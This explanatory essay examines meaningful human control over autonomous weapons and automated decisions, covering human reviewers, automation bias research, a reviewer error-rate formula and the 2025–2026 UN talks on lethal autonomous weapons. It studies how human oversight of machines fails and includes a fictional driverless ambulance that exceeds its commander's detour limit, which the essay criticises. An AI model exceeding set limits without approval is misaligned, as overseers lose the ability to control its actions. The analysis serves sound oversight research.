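Suppose a ship's defence gun must fire within ten seconds of detecting a missile to save the ship. An officer has switched the gun to automatic and can switch it off again. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with similar defences on ships, vehicles or bases, and regard these defences as under meaningful control. People set the rules for firing, decide when to activate the gun, and turn it off if the situation changes, for example when the ship enters a busy port.

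ICRAC's wording would rule the gun out, because nobody has time to deliberate about each missile. Under Article 36's wording, the answer depends on what counts as an attack. There has been a positive human action if the officer starts the attack by switching the gun to automatic, but not if each burst of fire is a separate attack.

The Delft conditions shift attention to whether the gun would hold its fire if the approaching object were an airliner in trouble. If the gun only measures speed and direction, it may shoot down an aircraft that everyone on board the ship would want to spare, and then it fails the tracking condition however alert the officer is. A similar failure occurred in 2003, early in the Iraq War, when the US Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft from its own side and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this incident as a real example of the accountability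 problem.

The officer can have causal power and epistemic access before the fight, when there is time to study the sea traffic and decide whether automatic fire is safe. Ten seconds probably gives the officer too little of either. Sterz and colleagues accept reflexes, but say that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning. The gun therefore seems controlled only if the officer made the earlier decision carefully and the gun can recognise the aircraft it is likely to meet.

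### A munition that searches for six hours

Suppose a crew launches a munition to search 500 square kilometres for enemy missile launchers. The munition can stay in the air for six hours and has no radio link. At launch, the crew has good reason to think no civilians are in the area. In the fourth hour, a family takes shelter beside one of the launchers.

The crew made an informed decision, and the launch was a positive action. Horowitz and Scharre accept "fire and forget" weapons, which nobody can call back, because trained operators understand how such a weapon will behave in a given environment. But the facts have far more time to change in four hours than in the minute a missile flies towards an aircraft the pilot has selected. Horowitz and Scharre's own think tank, CNAS (2016), recognised this difference when it said that weapons free to select their own targets over a wide area raise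 new legal, ethical and safety questions. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* addresses the same problem by proposing a three-part test of time, geography and discernment. A limit of twenty minutes and one valley would make the crew's information much more likely to stay accurate.

The Delft account and that of Sterz and colleagues differ on this case. Under the Delft account, the munition could meet the tracking condition even if nobody had watched it for hours, provided it could recognise the family and would hold its fire, as the commander would wish. For Sterz and colleagues, how well the munition performs does not affect whether someone is effectively overseeing it. The crew had causal power while it could still change the search area or cancel the launch, but it has none in the fourth hour, so nobody is effectively overseeing the munition. An army that adopted the Delft conditions would spend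 its money on better recognition, whereas one that followed Sterz and colleagues would want a radio link and someone at the other end.

Many campaigners would presumably still reject the munition that behaves as intended, because no person considered the strike on that launcher. Their objection is about dignity, which neither account was designed to address.

### A claim refused in moments

In the invented insurance case, suppose the doctor takes ten seconds to confirm the model's refusal. The ship's officer also has ten seconds, but that limit is set by the missile. The insurer chose the doctor's deadline and could extend it by hiring more doctors or sending each of them fewer files.

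If she sees only the model's verdict and a "confirm" button, she is in nearly the same position as the person with the light bulb. The requirements set out by Sterz and colleagues help identify the problem. She has causal power if her overrides stand, but only a pseudo-option if a manager routinely reverses them. She lacks epistemic access unless she can read the file. Her intentions may be good when she is hired but deteriorate if the company judges her by how many files she closes. Sterz and colleagues point out that even a duty to explain oneself can backfire, because people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

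Researchers have studied human oversight with close to ten seconds per decision. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to oversee software that had graded 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know the software's strengths and weaknesses so they could focus on likely mistakes. The workshops recorded experiences and wishes, so they don't show which method catches more errors, but they suggest that requiring people to review everything can use up the attention they need for effective oversight.

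The answer is less certain under Article 14(4), even if the insurer's model counts as high-risk under the Act. The provider could give overseers every ability the article lists by supplying a clear manual, a warning about automation bias, an override button and a way to halt the system. The insurer could then allow them ten seconds per file. A patient's lawyer would have to argue that nobody can interpret an output correctly in that time, or that the insurer has failed to support its overseers as Article 26(2) requires.

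Suppose managers set the model to refuse expensive claims, understand exactly what it does and are ready to answer for it. The outcome can be traced to them, and the model responds faithfully to their reasons. Under the Delft conditions, the model is then under meaningful human control unless the patient's need is among the relevant reasons, and the doctor makes no difference to that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that control is necessary for a good system but does not guarantee one. A legislator who wants to protect patients therefore has to specify which reasons count, because a requirement for "control" does not specify them.

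### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think "control" is the wrong word for what people should keep. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that it makes little sense to build machines that can act alone and then require somebody to supervise them closely. An enemy can jam the radio link needed for supervision, and waiting for a person gives up the advantage of speed. They would rather extend "mission command", which has Prussian roots, to treat machines as subordinates. Under this approach, a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the method to subordinates. Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for the related idea of giving instructions in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

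Their main illustration is a fictional rescue. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, chooses one of three routes, and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, and it takes the detour without waiting. The commander hears of this partway through and approves.

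Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working as it should, since the purpose of the order was to save the soldier's life. That argument is persuasive for an ambulance but alarming for a weapon, because the machine went beyond a limit when nobody could stop it, and approval came after the decision. A family sheltering beside a launcher would need the limit to hold when the radio fails. Human subordinates also exceed their orders, but they can be tried for it.

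Human command also differs less from meaningful human control than it seems to. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. That resembles ICRAC's version, but Horowitz and Scharre had already placed much of the control in planning, training and the decision to launch, and the Delft account does not require an operator. Human command seems most useful as a reminder that orders need precise limits, but someone still has to decide whether a machine may ever set those limits aside.

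### What vagueness buys and costs

The most common complaint about "meaningful human control" is that nobody knows what it requires. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the term has no universally accepted definition. They also report that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous, and that the US directive refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree only that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. The UN expert group has since switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

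Horowitz and Scharre make the best-known argument that strict versions of meaningful human control demand too much. They point out that even a sling would fail, because the thrower cannot call the stone back. This shows that a treaty in ICRAC's words would ban weapons no government will give up, but the argument is weaker when applied to new weapons. Being unable to recall a stone matters very little because it lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower aimed it, but it matters far more with a munition that spends six hours choosing its own target.

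Defenders of the term reply that its vagueness has been useful. Liu and Xu describe it as common ground between supporters and critics of autonomous technology, who share the aim but disagree about how to achieve it. A government that would have left talks over a ban on particular weapons could keep discussing a principle it did not yet have to apply. This is plausible, though it is hard to know whether the talks would have failed with a more precise term. Existing definitions also overlap. Hepworth and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that found four common elements: trained and informed operators, the means and time to intervene, thorough testing, and an accountability framework.

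Competing definitions of meaningful human control make a rule requiring it hard to enforce. Suppose a treaty required such control over every attack, and a state launched the six-hour munition. The state could point to its trained crew and lawful plan, its critics could point to the hours without a radio link, and each side could cite a published definition in support. An inspector would have to settle what the words meant before asking whether anyone had broken the rule.

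Civilian law has the same difficulty. Sterz and colleagues defend some vagueness, because a factory robot may need a stop button while an admissions tool may need only a way to disregard its ranking. But they warn that Article 14 leaves courts to work out what effective oversight means, and that lower courts may reach different answers. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details, but Sterz and colleagues think their standards may not survive a legal challenge, because Article 14 gives the bodies so little guidance.

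Regulators could write narrower rules for particular uses, such as a limit on how long a munition may search for a target, or a minimum time for a doctor to read a claim before refusing it. Each rule would cover fewer cases, and some would treat borderline cases arbitrarily. Inspectors could check compliance by measuring the time, although it would be harder to establish whether the doctor spent it thinking about the patient.

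## How often human reviewers catch a machine's errors

A doctor who has the file, the time and the authority to overrule the insurer's model may still let a wrong refusal through. She may also overturn a correct one. Whether her review improves the decisions depends on how often she makes each mistake and how often the model is wrong.

Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The final error rate is then

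e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

where e(1 − c) represents the errors that get through and (1 − e)w the errors that the reviewer adds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model refuses 1,000 claims and is wrong about 50 of them, so e is 5%. The doctor reviews all 1,000 and catches 20 of the errors (40%), missing the other 30. She also wrongly overturns 19 of the 950 justified refusals (2%). That makes 49 wrong decisions, or 4.9%, one fewer than without her review.

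The table gives the final error rate for other invented values of c and w, with e still at 5%.

| Errors caught (c) | 0.5% of correct outputs overridden (w) | 2% overridden | 5% overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| 40% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

Review lowers the error rate only if w, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, is below ec/(1 − e), where e is the model's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. For a doctor who catches 40% of the errors, that limit is about 2.1% when the model is wrong 5% of the time, and about 0.4% when it is wrong 1% of the time. With the more accurate model, a doctor who overturns one justified refusal in 200 (0.5%) adds more errors than she removes.

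Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. In the example, 20 patients get the rehabilitation they needed and the insurer pays for 19 courses it could have refused, which many people would consider a good trade. The formula also treats c as fixed, although c probably falls as the machine improves. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) gave volunteers a simulated baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

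### Students and pilots with an automated aid

Psychologists divide errors from automation bias into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the best-known experiment on both types, which she and her colleagues published in 1999.

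Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

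The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the others. But the aid alone would have been right on 88. Skitka's averages give a c of 47% and a w of 5.6%, if every failure to respond correctly to a correct prompt counts as an override. With these values, the formula gives a final error rate of 11.3%, compared with 12% for the aid alone. The students caught nearly half the aid's errors, but their mistakes on correct prompts cancelled almost all the benefit.

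Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

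Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in such simulations also tended to "remember" cues that would have supported their decision but had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely reports checking the evidence may therefore be mistaken.

### The Patriot crews

The first of the two Patriot shootdowns in the Iraq War came on 23 March 2003, when a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

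The board found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from around the world rather than the threat in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of air traffic. Their instructors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

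Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot on 2 April 2003 after the system classified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach might have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units. With so many chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate could be fatal. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

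Automation bias explains only part of the Tornado case. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that were always right and that contradicted the wrong instruction. The Patriot crew had only one independent check, the identification query, and it appeared to confirm the machine's mistake. More scepticism might have led the crew to wait, but they would also have needed a reason to think the symbol was wrong, which would most likely have come from the communications link they lacked.

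Knowing a little about AI may not protect operators from relying on it too much either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in hypothetical scenarios. Participants could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the pattern may differ among trained crews. The results still suggest that a short introduction to AI may not prevent overreliance.

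### Defendants, borrowers and job applicants

People who use risk scores in a court or bank usually have more time to decide than a Patriot missile crew. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. Seeing the score also raised their risk predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

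The experiments in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) covered loans as well as pretrial release. Participants could not reliably judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk against other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty. Counting errors would not detect this effect. If officials respond in the same way, introducing the score would change public policy without anyone voting for the change.

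Most of those participants were not professionals. For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

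The researchers assigned participants at random to decide alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally often, so the warning made little difference. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians, as the software did.

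Participants ignored much of what both systems recommended, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. They still took on the software's discriminatory bias, so they showed both algorithm aversion and automation bias, which are usually presented as opposites.

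The experiment's design may underestimate what reviewers can do at work. Participants had the same few facts about each applicant as the AI, so they had no extra knowledge with which to correct it. In follow-up interviews, they said they thought they were most useful in judging an applicant's particular circumstances, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should monitor outcomes and show overseers data on their own decisions, including possible biases.

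Hiring also raises the question of what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that an overseer and the system's provider may interpret fairness differently, and that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can establish the unbiased outcome. According to the paper, expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove such bias. In these cases c and w have no definite values until someone decides whose standard applies.

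### Doctors with a chatbot and programmers with an agent

Language models answer in fluent prose, often with reasons, so a wrong answer may look much like a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested whether doctors notice such errors. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

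The doctors who received only correct advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial was small and used written cases, and the model is now old. But the wrong advice still affected the doctors, even though they were free to ignore all the advice and had received longer training than most employers are likely to provide.

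With AI agents, the reviewer approves actions instead of answers. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, the AI company Anthropic (2026) reported how people used its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They had moved from the in-the-loop role towards the on-the-loop role, perhaps because they had tired of the approval prompts that Mitchell and colleagues describe, or because they had learned where their attention was useful. The figures do not show how many of the agent's mistakes users caught, so they cannot establish which explanation is right.

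### Where review helps

The review that Wilson and colleagues cited against combining people and machines also contains good evidence for doing so. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A person made the final decision in nearly all of them. On average across the experiments, combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the machine working alone.

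The average combines gains and losses. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One of the experiments illustrates the split with two tasks that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. At classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The error rate on birds fell from 27% for the AI alone to 10% for the combination, so participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust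 themselves.

This weakens the case for human review when its main purpose is to check very accurate systems. However, the results varied widely between experiments, and laboratory tasks may leave out the local knowledge that makes a reviewer useful.

A field study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supports that qualification. Call screeners there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a technical glitch that gave the screeners some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and the family's records.

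The screeners had independent information, which the participants in the hiring experiment and the Patriot crew largely lacked. Such information seems to matter more than a reviewer's professional title. Experience alone does not ensure that reviewers catch errors, since wrong suggestions from software have reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

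Training reduces some errors. Skitka ran a further experiment with 144 students, alone or in pairs, on the same simulator. Students who got the usual instructions followed 64% of the aid's wrong directions, while those taught about omission and commission errors followed 43%. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. No form of training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that such failures have several causes, and that organisations which blame "over-reliance" may choose training even though it cannot address all of them.

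A second person didn't help in that experiment either, as pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. This raises doubts about rules that rely on a second reviewer, such as the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification. But the students shared one screen, and the "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to solve. Separate checks, as the Act requires, may work better.

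Holding people accountable has had mixed results. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots they would have to answer for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

There is only weak evidence that explaining an AI's output helps reviewers catch its errors, though explanations are a popular remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants could see how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, but the generic AI still influenced them.

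Asking people to decide before they see the machine's output seems more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 participants, along with two other designs, in which people had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. As a group, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An insurer would also have to pay its doctors to read each file properly, which would remove much of the saving that led it to buy the model.

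Lower caseloads make sense when reviewers have too much to do. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers noticed far fewer failures of an automated engine monitor when they also had to fly and manage fuel than when monitoring was their only task. The same is very likely true of staff who, journalists have reported, approve military targets in about 20 seconds or insurance refusals in just over one second. But having too little to do is also dangerous. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted the operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision.

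Because a machine's real errors are rare, reviewers can be given planted ones to find. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of screening with many targets, and feedback on each answer, helped volunteers find more targets when these became rare again. The volunteers improved mainly by becoming readier to report a target, so false alarms would tend to rise too. In the insurer's case, reviewers would catch a larger share of errors (c) but also wrongly overturn a larger share of correct decisions (w). If the machine's error rate (e) is 5%, raising c from 40% to 60% removes one error per hundred claims, and a rise in w from 2% to just over 3% would cancel the gain.

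### What the rules assume

Few rules require anyone to check whether a proposed reviewer catches errors. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents, and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. The assumption that they can has persisted, and Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

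Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring a government agency to publish evidence that its planned oversight works, and to obtain democratic approval, before it could use an algorithm. That seems right for high-stakes decisions, but the evidence takes some effort to collect. Suppose an agency tests its staff on 1,000 past cases with known correct answers, and they catch 20 of the algorithm's 50 errors. Its estimate of c is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If staff also overrode 2% of the correct outputs, review would increase the total number of errors at the low end of that range and reduce it by about one in six at the high end.

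## The proposed international rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general law of war applies to them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Since 2014 governments have discussed new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. From 2024 to 2026 a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired an expert group that held 30 days of formal meetings on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be a treaty or only guidance.

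### Two tiers, and weapons that target people

Many supporters of a treaty favour two tiers of rules. The first would ban weapons that no army could use lawfully, along with those whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit. The second would allow other weapons under conditions, such as limits on where and for how long they may search for targets. A munition that attacked any source of heat in a town would be banned, because its users couldn't know whether it would hit a tank or a kitchen. A munition that recognised one type of warship could still be used in a defined area of open sea.

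The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC said it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who were wounded, sick or surrendering. It also feared that armed groups and criminals would acquire them, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

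The argument about surrendering soldiers would weaken if software could reliably recognise a surrender. But better and cheaper weapons would attract more buyers, which would strengthen the argument about criminals.

The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that react to people or are programmed to search for them. A munition that searches for tanks would remain legal, even though it kills the crew. Anyone who believes that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity would presumably object to that munition too.

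The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons aimed at objects to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target in that time.

### The draft of 18 December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that In den Bosch revised as the talks went on. The group's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) set out wording on which members had reached provisional consensus.

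The proposed rules define a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand, or if it only destroys objects. The munition in the earlier example, which searches for six hours, therefore counts even though its crew told it to look for missile launchers.

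The draft prohibits the use of such weapons in three situations:

- when the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, strikes indiscriminately or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law;
- when its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as that law requires in the circumstances;
- when the target is the civilian population, individual civilians or civilian objects.

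States also must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures.

Most of this repeats existing law, which already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. The prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate is the most useful of the three, because it means a commander should not use a weapon without knowing what it will do. But it depends on what international humanitarian law requires, so governments that disagree about the law would also disagree about the prohibition.

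For weapons that pass these tests, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures that states "should" take, a weaker word than the "prohibited" of the other tier:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- Restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that the weapon can carry out autonomously.
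- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use.
- Ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft rules set no numerical limits. The munition's crew would have to limit the area and duration of its use, but 500 square kilometres and six hours might be acceptable if the crew could show that it understood the likely effects. The munition could also be allowed without a radio link if it destroyed itself when its fuel ran low. However, this would not protect a family that took shelter beside a launcher in the fourth hour, when the munition could still attack.

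The measure on mission parameters is stricter than the view of Hepworth and colleagues, who approved of a driverless ambulance that exceeded its commander's limit on a detour. A munition that widened its own search area after finding no targets would violate the measure. None of the measures requires a person to approve each strike.

The draft also calls on states to carry out legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, reduce automation bias and investigate incidents. Each state would do this itself, since the draft does not provide for outside inspection.

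### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its non-binding final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the talks ran late because of opposition from states such as the United States and Russia, and Stop Killer Robots complained that states had diluted three years of work in the last hours.

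Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, listed what the final version left out. The chair had explained some of the deletions in a session on 3 September, according to the automatic, unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The table draws on both accounts.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
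|---|---|---|
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | No reference |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States must refrain if the weapon cannot comply with the law | No such paragraph |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular international humanitarian law | International humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
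| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No reference, though the draft of July 2026 required all four | No reference |

Predictability and the three related requirements were added late, and states then removed them. The ICRC had urged states to keep the requirements because they gave practical effect to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. A requirement to explain results might have exposed the wolf-and-husky software's reliance on snow, which a good test record would not have done. According to the chair, some delegations objected that the four requirements were not agreed terms in international humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation.

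The chair gave a different reason for removing the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He said some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that buyers would divert such weapons to others. The text now has neither that paragraph nor any reference to design and development, so it concentrates on how armies use a weapon, after its makers have already decided much of what it can do.

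The applicable law is less clear than the table suggests. When the chair presented the report the following week, he said its aim was compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That phrase could include some human rights law.

States also reworked the definition, and shortly before they adopted it, the chair recorded how the group understood the new version. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. But it distinguishes between a specific group of targets that military personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. An attack seems to fall outside the definition if an officer picks out six tanks on a road and sends a munition after them, but it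 falls within the definition if she sends the munition to destroy any tank it finds in the valley.

The United States had made a similar distinction earlier, in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), using the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank he has identified, but autonomous if he sends it to loiter over an area and find one. The distinction is sensible, but it means that nobody can tell from the missile alone which rules apply.

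Human Rights Watch still considered the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The text defined autonomous weapons, restricted those that could not comply with the law, and affirmed that compliance requires human control and judgement.

### The dispute over "context-appropriate" and "control"

The December draft includes the principle that international humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and people, not machines. Supporters of a rule on human control can argue that people need some control over a weapon to meet those obligations. Opponents can reply that the law requires attacks to be lawful but doesn't specify how an army must ensure this. The term "context-appropriate" was a compromise between these views, since it allows a ship's missile defence to run with less supervision than a drone over a town. It also lets each government decide what its context requires.

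The United States objected even to this wording, arguing that the phrase was new and that international humanitarian law does not require such control (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the US military academy at West Point, describes consistent American opposition to fixed formulas of this kind. The US directive uses the word "judgment". An officer can exercise judgment before launch and then leave the weapon alone, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still intervene.

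Turkey shared this concern. On 4 September its delegate told the group that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, and did not want the text to bind it to those rules indirectly. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a treaty and rejected any duty to share source code or training data.

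At the September meeting to prepare for the Review Conference, Russia's delegate accepted the word "control". He called human control an important way to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the law, but said that each state should choose its form and method. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that such weapons could reduce harm in war. Under Russia's approach, a state could call almost any arrangement human control, and other governments would have no agreed standard for disputing it.

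The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that Israel joined the United States and Russia in voting against a separate General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2025. The American delegation explained its vote by warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Israel's vote suggests that it too resists new international processes on military AI, but the meaning of "control" was not the resolution's central issue.

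Austria wanted a common standard because it feared that many different national interpretations would undermine international law. Its delegate said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. The ICRC cared most about the specific measures listed under the phrase, since these set out what commanders should do in practice. It warned states not to lose that detail.

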